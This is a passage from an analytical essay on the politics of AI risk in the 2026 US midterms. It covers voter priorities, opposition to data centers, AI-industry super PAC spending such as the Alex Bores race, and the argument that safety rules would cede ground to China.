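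She also has to consider what else she could say. If an advertisement about electricity bills would win over 2 percent of her opponent's 48,000 voters, her lead would grow by 1,920. Giving the speech about AI in the top row instead would leave her lead 1,760 votes smaller, even though nobody has punished her for giving it.

However, low salience also makes speaking less risky, because if few voters will switch over AI, few will desert a member who calls it a threat to humanity. A member with a lead of 30,000 votes could ignore every row of the table, and most House members hold fairly safe seats. Some of them worry more about a primary, where a small group of motivated voters matters more than it does in November. If electoral incentives were the main barrier, members with safe seats would probably have spoken earlier than those in close races. A researcher could test this by comparing Amram's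 grades of members' statements with their margins of victory.

### Why preventing disasters earns little reward

Voters may not reward a legislator for helping to prevent a catastrophe. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party won more votes where the government spent more on relief, but not where it spent more on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

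People who receive disaster relief know they have received it, and they are paying attention when it arrives. When preparedness works, a flood does less harm, but hardly anyone can see the difference. Presidents therefore have a reason to spend too little on prevention, even if voters would be better off with more.

The problem is worse for AI. Counties flood repeatedly, so voters can compare a well-prepared county with a badly prepared one, but no one can make that comparison for permanent loss of human control. If Congress passed strict rules and nothing terrible happened, opponents of the rules could say the danger had never been real, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. If AI did cause human extinction, there would be no later election in which voters could reward the people who had warned about it.

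Healy and Malhotra studied presidents and spending, not speeches by legislators. Voters may overlook a grant for flood defenses but notice a senator who warns about AI on television every week. Those warnings can earn her a reputation for seriousness before anyone knows whether her policies worked. The findings are therefore better evidence that officials will underinvest in preventing an AI catastrophe than that they will avoid mentioning one.

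### What congressional aides think voters want

Members of Congress learn much of what they know about their voters from their staff, who can be badly wrong. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional aides in 2016 to estimate what share of their constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers, limits on carbon emissions and a higher minimum wage. The aides' answers were often far from estimates of opinion in each state or district based on large surveys, and Republican aides missed by more on average.

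Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had a less accurate picture of their constituents. Aides also tended to assume constituents shared their own views. Relying on business groups may not have caused the errors, since an office that already misreads its district may prefer to meet with such groups. The survey was also small, with about a hundred aides.

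The survey did not cover AI, but if the same pattern holds, an aide who mostly hears about AI from company lobbyists will underestimate how many constituents want it slowed. Aides could easily correct this mistake by checking public polls on AI, which are lopsided, but they underestimated support for background checks even though those polls were lopsided too.

In April 2026, Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6 percent included AI or data centers, while 93 percent included the cost of living (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Echelon Insights' June poll suggests that the staffers judged voters' priorities about right.

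A member's staff can misjudge whether voters agree and still be right that few will vote on the issue. Even an aide who accepted every poll on slowing AI could advise the member to talk about prices instead.

### How data centers became a voting issue

By autumn, one AI issue, data centers, did seem to be moving votes. The day after the election, Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races and that super PACs favoring the AI industry had struggled to turn their spending into wins.

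The polls fit that account. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,765 adults from the Thursday to the Monday before the election. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 42 percent of registered voters called limiting the construction of data centers for AI very important or the most important issue. That was slightly more than the 38 percent who said the same of keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, a subject on which candidates had campaigned for years.

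Gallup asks voters to rate each issue separately. In 2018 its question began "How important will each of the following issues be to your vote", and the answers ranged from "extremely important" to "not that important" (Gallup, 2018). In Gallup's October 2026 survey, 30 percent rated data center construction extremely important, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran, EconoTimes reported. Some of the 30 percent may want more data centers, but opponents outnumber supporters. In YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters on 27–30 October, 52 percent called new data centers bad for the country and 26 percent called them good.

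None of this makes data centers the main reason for the election result. Voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Lange reports that 48 percent of people who had voted or planned to vote saw their ballot as a vote against Donald Trump. Data centers probably mattered most in races near a proposed site, and perhaps wherever voters blamed them for higher electricity bills.

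People object to data centers for reasons they can see or hear. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Local critics complain that the buildings are loud, lower property values and use up energy and water, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In New Jersey, one woman told the officials who could stop a particular project to end it, resign or face legal action.

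### Why officials answer with nearer harms

An official responding to public anger about AI can choose among several harms, and extinction is usually the least rewarding choice. A promise to lower electricity bills addresses the cost of living, the issue voters care about most. If the promise works, people see the result on a bill before the next election. Cutting bills is therefore more like disaster relief than disaster preparedness. Unsurprisingly, the AI measure closest to passing that September dealt with electricity costs.

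Jobs have similar advantages as an issue. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27 percent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. An elected official can offer Theusch retraining or limits on driverless trucks, but would find it much harder to describe what they would do for him about superintelligence, which he may not have asked about.

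Voters can also tell lawmakers how AI has affected their children or their privacy, which they can't do for an extinction that hasn't happened. Parents, for example, can describe what happened at their child's school. Stokel-Walker lists AI's role in education and AI surveillance in neighborhoods among the questions Americans are grappling with, along with jobs and data centers.

A member who concentrates on these subjects may sincerely think they matter most. But a member who privately fears loss of control has the same incentive to talk about power bills, because that is what gets applause. The most plausible way for low salience to keep an official from using catastrophic framing is probably that the official never gets around to mentioning a fear, rather than deciding to hide it.

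### Whether one worry leads to another

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe might welcome these nearer concerns. Training frontier AI requires enormous amounts of computing, so strict limits on data centers would slow it whatever the voters' motives. Anger about a local data center may also lead people to ask what the companies are trying to develop there. Gold reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. A candidate could use that principle to oppose both data centers and superintelligence.

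Polls offer some support for this. Concern about AI's environmental impact grew over the year to September, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Democrats are the most opposed to nearby data centers, and liberals are the group whose fear of extinction grew. One worry may have increased the other, but many Democrats distrust Trump and the executives who work with him, which could have produced both.

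Nearly 55 percent of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home, according to CNBC figures cited in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). At least some of these people want AI development to continue but don't want a data center nearby. A developer could satisfy them by choosing a different site or paying for its own power, without making AI any safer.

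A legislator who campaigns against data centers hasn't necessarily moved any closer to describing AI as a catastrophic risk. The case that one leads to the other would be stronger if legislators who first spoke about power bills later spoke about loss of control and their voters followed, and weaker if their interest in AI ended with the local project. Concern about human control is probably more likely than concern about electricity to lead to concern about catastrophe, because about eight in ten Americans already consider human control a high priority and it is close to what people who fear catastrophe want to protect.

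### What would raise salience

Voters can't use AI policy to choose between two candidates who both favor "responsible innovation." A challenger can run advertisements about an incumbent's vote against safety rules, but Congress has held so few votes on AI safety that most challengers have had no record to attack. A recorded vote on a bill such as Hawley and Blumenthal's would therefore help voters compare candidates even if the bill failed.

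An accident with identifiable victims would probably move AI up voters' list of priorities faster than any campaigner could, as disasters tend to do. Politicians can also move it up by talking about it, since voters learn partly from candidates which subjects an election is about. But candidates rarely discuss AI because voters rank it low, which helps keep the ranking low.

Data centers almost certainly became more important to voters during 2026, given how many candidates and voters were treating them as an election issue by November. The evidence that catastrophic risk did too is thin. The June, September and October rankings come from different questions, so they don't form a trend, and some of the people who ranked AI among their most important issues in October were surely thinking of jobs or electricity. Pollsters would learn more by repeating one question every few months, with separate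 answers for data centers, jobs and loss of control, and by asking people whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over each issue.

Low salience didn't stop dozens of members from calling for urgent action on AI in September, the same month that voters in the poll for Bores's group ranked the issue last.

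## Campaign money from the AI industry

Few voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, but some donors do, and those donors can pay for advertisements on any subject. A member of Congress who warns about superintelligence could lose votes because of commercials that never mention it. Money can explain officials' silence only if they expect AI donors to affect their careers and think that talking about catastrophe would lose them those donors' support or provoke an attack.

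Campaign money could discourage officials from warning about AI through dependence or deterrence. Under dependence, officials avoid offending the people who fund them. If this matters, officials who take the most from AI donors should say less about the danger than similar colleagues who take little. Under deterrence, officials fear that somebody will spend money against them, which can keep an official quiet even if they have never received a dollar from the industry. That fear should grow when a political committee announces a large fund and shrink when candidates it opposes win. Deterrence is hard to detect in campaign filings because donors don't have to spend the money if the threat works.

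### What donors get from a congressional office

The best experiment on dependence, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), involved a proposed chemical ban rather than AI. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted House members to cosponsor the ban. In summer 2013 the group emailed 191 congressional offices to ask for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local people, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to a random third of the offices called these people donors, and the rest called them constituents.

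The member or chief of staff agreed to meet the group in 12.5 percent of the offices told that the attendees were donors (eight of 64) and in 2.4 percent of the others (three of 127). Counting all senior staff, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. About half of both sets of offices agreed to some kind of meeting, so donors were no more likely to get a meeting overall.

The emails didn't mention donations to that particular member, so the offices weren't clearly repaying a favor. They may have hoped for a future donation. Kalla and Broockman also suggest that legislators may court donors to keep them from funding an opponent. Their experiment doesn't show which of these motives applied.

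The experiment in Congress also measured access, not what members said or did afterwards. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez), a later experiment with US city governments, used public records requests and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But the clerks who handle these requests usually aren't running for office, so this result is only weak evidence against the one from Congress.

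AI companies and their executives give directly to members of Congress. Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists about $104,000 for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and $109,000 for Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker. It also lists $89,000 for Ben Ray Luján and $73,000 for John Hickenlooper, senators who both called for a select committee on AI. The contributions evidently didn't stop them from speaking out, although some may have come from executives who favor regulation.

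Ties to the industry are an unreliable guide to officials' views on catastrophic risk in other cases too. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported in January that eleven advocacy groups had accused the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI of having deep ties to big technology companies. One of those leaders, Ted Lieu, had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Political consultants and advocates also told Axios that some Democrats may fear losing more support from Silicon Valley, which had moved sharply to the right. This suggests that dependence on the industry may affect the party's general attitude toward it, but nobody in the article mentioned extinction.

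### The crypto model and Leading the Future

The AI industry copied its election strategy from cryptocurrency companies. The crypto companies' super PAC, Fairshake, spent roughly $130 million in the 2024 elections and helped defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had long criticised crypto. Brian Armstrong, whose company Coinbase was a major donor, wrote afterwards that Washington had learned "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", according to the Financial Times article *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*.

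*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how a committee builds an enormous fund, then punishes candidates who want to regulate the industry and gives generously to allies, or possible allies, in both parties.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had advised Fairshake. The group wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws, an arrangement known as preemption.

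The super PAC Leading the Future announced in spring 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Federal filings show about $81 million of that, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, including $75 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

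The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, so the same donors can fund opposite appeals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior".

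Most of the network's advertisements in Texas didn't mention artificial intelligence, according to The Texas Tribune. Even when polls show that voters want AI regulated, an official can't feel safe, because the network can campaign on issues those voters care about more.

Brian Roberts, a government professor, told The Texas Tribune that these groups mainly try to elect "kindred spirits" who already agree with them. If Roberts is right, the money affects who sits in Congress more than what members are willing to say. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, thought it could also influence sitting members. In his view, members will at least listen to the industry because it will presumably keep spending, and they "may be afraid of making them angry".

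### Public First and the promise of protection

Public First, a rival network, started a few months after Leading the Future. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. A nonprofit, Public First Action, funds one super PAC for each party and a bipartisan one.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The money for campaigns had to come from others, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

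Carson has said, in effect, that the network exists to counter deterrence. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he said it wants candidates to know they needn't fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they take up AI policy. By the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Carson promised that no official who supported safeguards would "stand alone".

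The promise covers safeguards, a broader category than catastrophic risk. In the same announcement, Stewart talked about protecting children, defending workers and keeping technology from China. Public First also spent about $260,000 in Nebraska's Republican primary to help Pete Ricketts, whose public worry about advanced AI is that China will get it first. A candidate could win this network's support without mentioning extinction, and might reasonably conclude that it was wiser not to mention it.

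### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks opposed each other directly only once, in the Democratic primary to succeed Rep. Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from his Manhattan seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator and former engineer at the data company Palantir who had written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025.

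The group wanted a federal framework to override state safety laws like the one Bores wrote, so he was an obvious opponent. Vlasto gave another reason for opposing him, telling the Financial Times that Bores was the "puppet of an extreme movement" that wants immediate curbs on AI. In an earlier interview for *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Vlasto had identified the movement as effective altruism, which includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe.

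Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought both networks were also sending a signal to other politicians. He took Leading the Future's message to be that anyone who leads a push to regulate AI without the industry's input will become a target (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, by Sledge's count. Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Rogelberg's total of $27 million apparently includes other committees that supported Bores.

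Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety rules, argued that the attack had helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future stepped in, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result.

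That account is plausible, but Public First's $13.2 million must have helped too, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The result is therefore poor evidence that the industry's money beat Bores, but better evidence that an industry attack doesn't have to ruin a candidate, at least when a wealthy ally responds.

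### How one costly race can quiet many members

Bores wrote an AI safety law, faced $8.2 million of hostile spending and lost. Lasher, who had cosponsored the same law, didn't become the industry's target. Even if the attack didn't decide the race, a member of Congress could still conclude that it is safest to support regulation without becoming its best-known champion. That would discourage catastrophic framing in particular, because a politician who warns of human extinction tends to get noticed.

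A committee doesn't have enough money to punish everyone, so the risk to each member depends on how many others describe AI as a catastrophic risk. In October, Leading the Future's network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That would pay for about four more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. Suppose the network picks its targets at random from the members who describe AI this way, and an attack lowers a member's chance of re-election by ten percentage points (an invented figure).

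| Members who speak | Chance that the network attacks a given speaker | Average loss in that speaker's chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 10 points |
| 11 | 36% | 3.6 points |
| 162 | 2.5% | 0.25 points |

Roe found 11 members concerned about safety in January 2026, while Amram's looser count from November was 162. If only 11 speak out, each runs a serious risk for a speech that may win hardly any votes. The risk to each is small if 162 do, and donors would need about $1.3 billion to attack them all.

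The fund therefore frightens members most when few of them have spoken. Each may stay silent to avoid being among the first four, even though all would be fairly safe if they spoke together. In that case the donors keep their $34 million, and campaign filings show no sign of the fund's effect.

Real committees choose their targets deliberately. They would probably attack the most prominent speakers, or those most likely to lose, so a member in a close race has more to fear than the average suggests. Donors can also refill the fund quickly. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $25 million on a single day in February 2026.

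### What Democrats heard in 2026

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that leading Democratic consultants had told candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had amassed more than $300 million. People close to four campaigns confirmed it. The consultants gave this advice even though the party's internal polls showed wide support for tougher rules on AI.

Alex Jacquez, a former Democratic and White House adviser, told the Financial Times that there was a "chilling effect" on campaigns. He said a candidate has little to gain by attracting $20 million of hostile spending, so it is often "easier to say nothing." Sen. Mark Kelly of Arizona, who was raising money for other Democrats, agreed that corporate money has this effect in both parties.

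This is the most direct evidence of deterrence, because it includes both the threat and the advice to stay quiet. Democrats worried about AI money specifically mentioned what Fairshake did in 2024. But most of the sources were anonymous, and the advice was against provoking the industry at all, so it would have discouraged a candidate from attacking data centers or chatbots as much as from warning about loss of control. Consultants may also exaggerate such threats, since nobody blames them when a candidate stays quiet.

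Others in the party thought the advice was wrong. Alyssa Cass, a consultant for Bores, called it "a culture of fear that is divorced from the reality on the ground." Cooper Teboe, a strategist for Rep. Ro Khanna, thought criticising AI was about the best political fight available. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez pledged to take no money from AI interests and urged other Democrats to do the same.

The paper found only a handful of Democratic candidates who had put AI at the center of their campaigns. One was Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan. He won in November, although a conservative AI group had spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

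### Where the money went in November

Leading the Future was much less aggressive in the general election than the consultants had feared. It spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge reports that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that AI super PACs put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Observers told him the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become.

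The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had been decided. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate. The total is therefore a poor measure of how AI money fared, so the table below includes only the AI money from White's race-by-race notes.

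| Race | AI group and its side | Amount | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (R) | $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost in November |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
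| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, against Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
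| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is the conservative group that opposed El-Sayed. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation. By other counts, the South Carolina spending was closer to $5 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won there, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

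Public First overstated its side's success when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". All seven losing candidates whom AI groups had supported were Republicans in a year when Democrats took both chambers, and one of them was Public First's own choice in Alabama. Many would probably have lost without any AI money. The results show that a few million dollars couldn't rescue a candidate in a bad year, but not that the money did any harm.

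Leading the Future has described its record more favorably. During the primaries, its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success" had let the group expand into more races. The winners it had backed included Melissa Bean in Illinois and Buckhout in North Carolina. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A high win rate can mislead, because a committee can raise it by supporting candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for the crypto committee Fairshake, which claimed 86 winners in 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only ten of the 18 competitive races.

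Spending on safe seats isn't necessarily wasted, because the new members will know who helped them and may take that group's calls. When Leading the Future moved its money from attacking opponents to supporting likely winners, it was relying less on deterring politicians from opposing it and more on their dependence on its support.

### Whether money predicts who speaks

If fear of hostile campaign spending keeps members of Congress quiet about catastrophic AI risk, the first to speak should be those it can't easily hurt. Some early speakers fit this description. Bernie Sanders raises most of his campaign money from small donors. He, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal weren't up for election in 2026, and Mitt Romney was about to retire when he raised the subject in 2024.

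A safe seat protects a politician less than it seems to, because opponents can spend money in the primary. Leading the Future attacked Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, which is safely Democratic. Having more time until the next election may protect members better. In Amram's count, 42 percent of senators, who serve six-year terms, had taken catastrophic risk seriously, compared with about 28 percent of House members, who serve two. Deterrence could explain this gap, but so could the greater attention that reporters pay to senators, or Amram's more thorough checking of senators' grades.

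Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025, so fear of it can't explain why so few members described AI as a catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024. Members could have feared an AI version of Fairshake after Brown's defeat in November 2024, but probably not earlier. Dependence on donations could go back further, since technology executives were giving to campaigns long before there was an AI super PAC. The British parliamentarians who were reluctant to sign ControlAI's statement in 2024 had no super PACs to fear.

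The increase in September 2026 doesn't fit well either. Dozens of members called for urgent action when deterrence should have been near its strongest, since the election was only weeks away and Leading the Future still had more than $30 million. Perhaps members had noticed that the group was avoiding close races, or perhaps so many spoke at once that no one felt exposed. Either way, the threat didn't stop them once there was alarming news to respond to.

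Campaign money probably made some Democratic candidates more cautious about AI in the first half of 2026, when the consultants were giving their advice and nobody knew how Bores would do. It explains much less about earlier years. Most of the evidence is about members who avoided a fight over regulation, so it is hard to say how many of them would otherwise have warned of catastrophe.

### What would weaken the barrier before 2028

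Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million. That is enough for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores, but four donors supplied most of the original fund and could replace it at any time. The fund's size in 2028 will depend mainly on whether those donors agree with Altman that the money isn't working.

Brown's return to the Senate may matter more than any AI race. Democrats worried about AI money used to cite his 2024 defeat, but two years later he won despite far more spending against him. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence in Congress rested on lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. Candidates may remember the defeat longer than the comeback, but consultants will find it harder to persuade them to keep quiet about AI in 2028.

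Some candidates have made the money a campaign issue. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had proposed an AI transparency bill that the White House pressured him to drop. He criticised AI super PACs while running for the state senate, and won. This tactic should work best where voters can see who is paying. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Stricter enforcement of those rules would make it harder for AI investors to fund attacks on a candidate without voters knowing.

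Public First can make candidates less afraid of an attack by promising to answer it. Its two party committees had spent about $26 million on campaigns by 1 December 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its companion page, *Defending Our Values PAC*. But a candidate who accepts this help gives opponents a new line of attack. Vlasto, for example, called Bores a puppet. Critics already say that Anthropic is promoting rules that would benefit its own business, and a candidate can't easily prove them wrong because Public First Action keeps most of its donors secret.

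Axios reported that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Donald Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to oppose. The scores could make deterrence more precise, since a Republican who warned about losing control of AI could expect opposition in a primary. Members would have less to fear if many of them had low scores, because the group couldn't afford to campaign against them all.

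## The charge of ceding ground to China

Anyone can accuse an official of helping China, and it costs nothing, whereas a hostile super PAC costs millions of dollars. The accusation can hurt even an official with a safe seat, and it is especially awkward for Republicans because the president says much the same thing.

The accusation rests on the claims that the first country to build far more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage, that safety rules would slow American companies down but not China, and that an official who stresses catastrophe builds support for such rules. If all three are true, that official helps China win. An official who can refute any one of them can answer the charge.

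### Whether the first country would keep its lead

At a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Rep. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and "set the rules for the rest of the world", according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

The New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China* describes superintelligent systems as able to get smarter on their own. If so, a rival only a few months behind could fall further behind every month. Even some people who fear losing control of AI want the United States to stay ahead. In a May 2026 policy paper quoted by Backer (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI would soon be powerful enough to "alter the balance of power among nations".

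Torres compared the race to the Manhattan Project, but the comparison only partly supports his argument. The United States built the first atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. A lead in AI might last longer because AI, unlike a bomb, could be used to design a better version of itself.

A deeper objection is that a country gains an advantage from superintelligence only if it can control it. Mark Beall, a witness at the same hearing who helped set up the Pentagon's AI center and now works for an advocacy group, said in his written statement that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). The more powerful someone expects AI to be, the more they should worry about whether its builders could control it. To defend his argument, Torres would have to answer that worry, and he didn't do so at the hearing.

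Politicians also disagree about what winning means. *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* (Leicht) describes conservatives as divided between economic, cultural and military ideas of victory, which often call for different policies. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026), Sen. Mark Kelly, the Arizona Democrat, wants to change the goal of any race to economic opportunity for all Americans.

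### How much safety rules would slow the United States

Thierer, a technology policy analyst, warned a House committee that proposed AI regulations would weaken American competitiveness and national security. *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, similarly calls rules meant to slow AI "a fool's errand", because the technology would advance anyway and its course would be worse under Chinese leadership. But Third Way also thought it dangerous to reject all regulation.

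Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House committee that he saw no trade-off so far between safety and winning. He said that seat belts and airbags helped carmakers sell more cars, and that reliable AI would attract customers in the same way. Beall gave another reason to act early. He said that lax oversight of nuclear energy may have led to an accident, after which regulators overcorrected and the country lost much of the benefit of nuclear power.

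Clark's comparison works for chatbots that businesses want to trust, but not for a decision to hold back a dangerous model for a year, which would clearly lose time. The commentator Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with Clark about the present but expected far more real trade-offs later.

Beall also pointed out that the relative speed of the two countries is what matters. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, safety rules cut its pace by a share s, and something else cuts China's pace by a share c. After t months, the American lead is L + (c − s)t, measured in months of progress at the original pace. The table uses invented figures and starts from a lead of eight months.

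| Cut in American pace | Cut in Chinese pace | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 3.2 months |
| 20% | 10% | 5.6 months |
| 20% | 30% | 10.4 months |
| 40% | 0% | China leads by 1.6 months |

Moderate rules would shrink this lead without ending it, and the lead would grow if the United States also slowed China down. But the formula assumes steady progress. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, a few months lost early could matter much more.

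The size of the lead therefore matters, and it varies across the industry. In June 2025 Clark put China "multiple years" behind the Taiwanese and Dutch companies that lead in making advanced chips. Torres noted that China was far ahead in building power plants, having added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in America. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported after a summit in May 2026 that Chinese model developers had "closed the gap" in recent months. That overstates their progress, because American companies still had the best public models at the end of the year.

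### Whether China would slow down too

Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist who testified beside Clark and Beall, worried that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong. He suspected that China was not having a similar conversation about the risks. Clark gave that suspicion some support, saying that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had the same dangerous abilities as American ones but lacked the safeguards. The main sign of intervention he saw was that the models had been trained to follow party doctrine.

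There is now good evidence that people in China are discussing AI risk, at least in public. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* describes a discussion on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026, which Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined, about dangers that no country can manage alone. That September, Xi Jinping visited the White House and called for AI to remain under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

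Xi's words don't prove that China would slow down. The country that is behind gains if the leading country pauses, so Xi would have a reason to urge caution even if he didn't fear AI. But he may also be sincere. Mahnken expected the party to use AI to tighten its hold on Chinese society, and an AI system that nobody can control would be useless for that.

Mahnken also called China "a fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. If he is right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, as in the table's second row, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from a conservative-leaning think tank, argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, but that Washington must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

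Even if China would never slow down, that wouldn't mean officials should keep quiet about catastrophe. An official can describe AI as a catastrophic risk and ask for better testing, tighter controls on chips or a treaty that binds both countries. People who make the charge treat every warning as a call for the United States to stop alone, but few officials who give warnings have asked for that.

### How politicians use the charge

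Vice President JD Vance made the argument in a speech to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Stokel-Walker reports that Vance warned European leaders against burdensome rules and named American leadership in AI as one of the administration's four priorities. Stokel-Walker also writes that Vance believes restrictions on American companies could give Beijing a strategic advantage, and that he later voiced suspicion of those companies as well.

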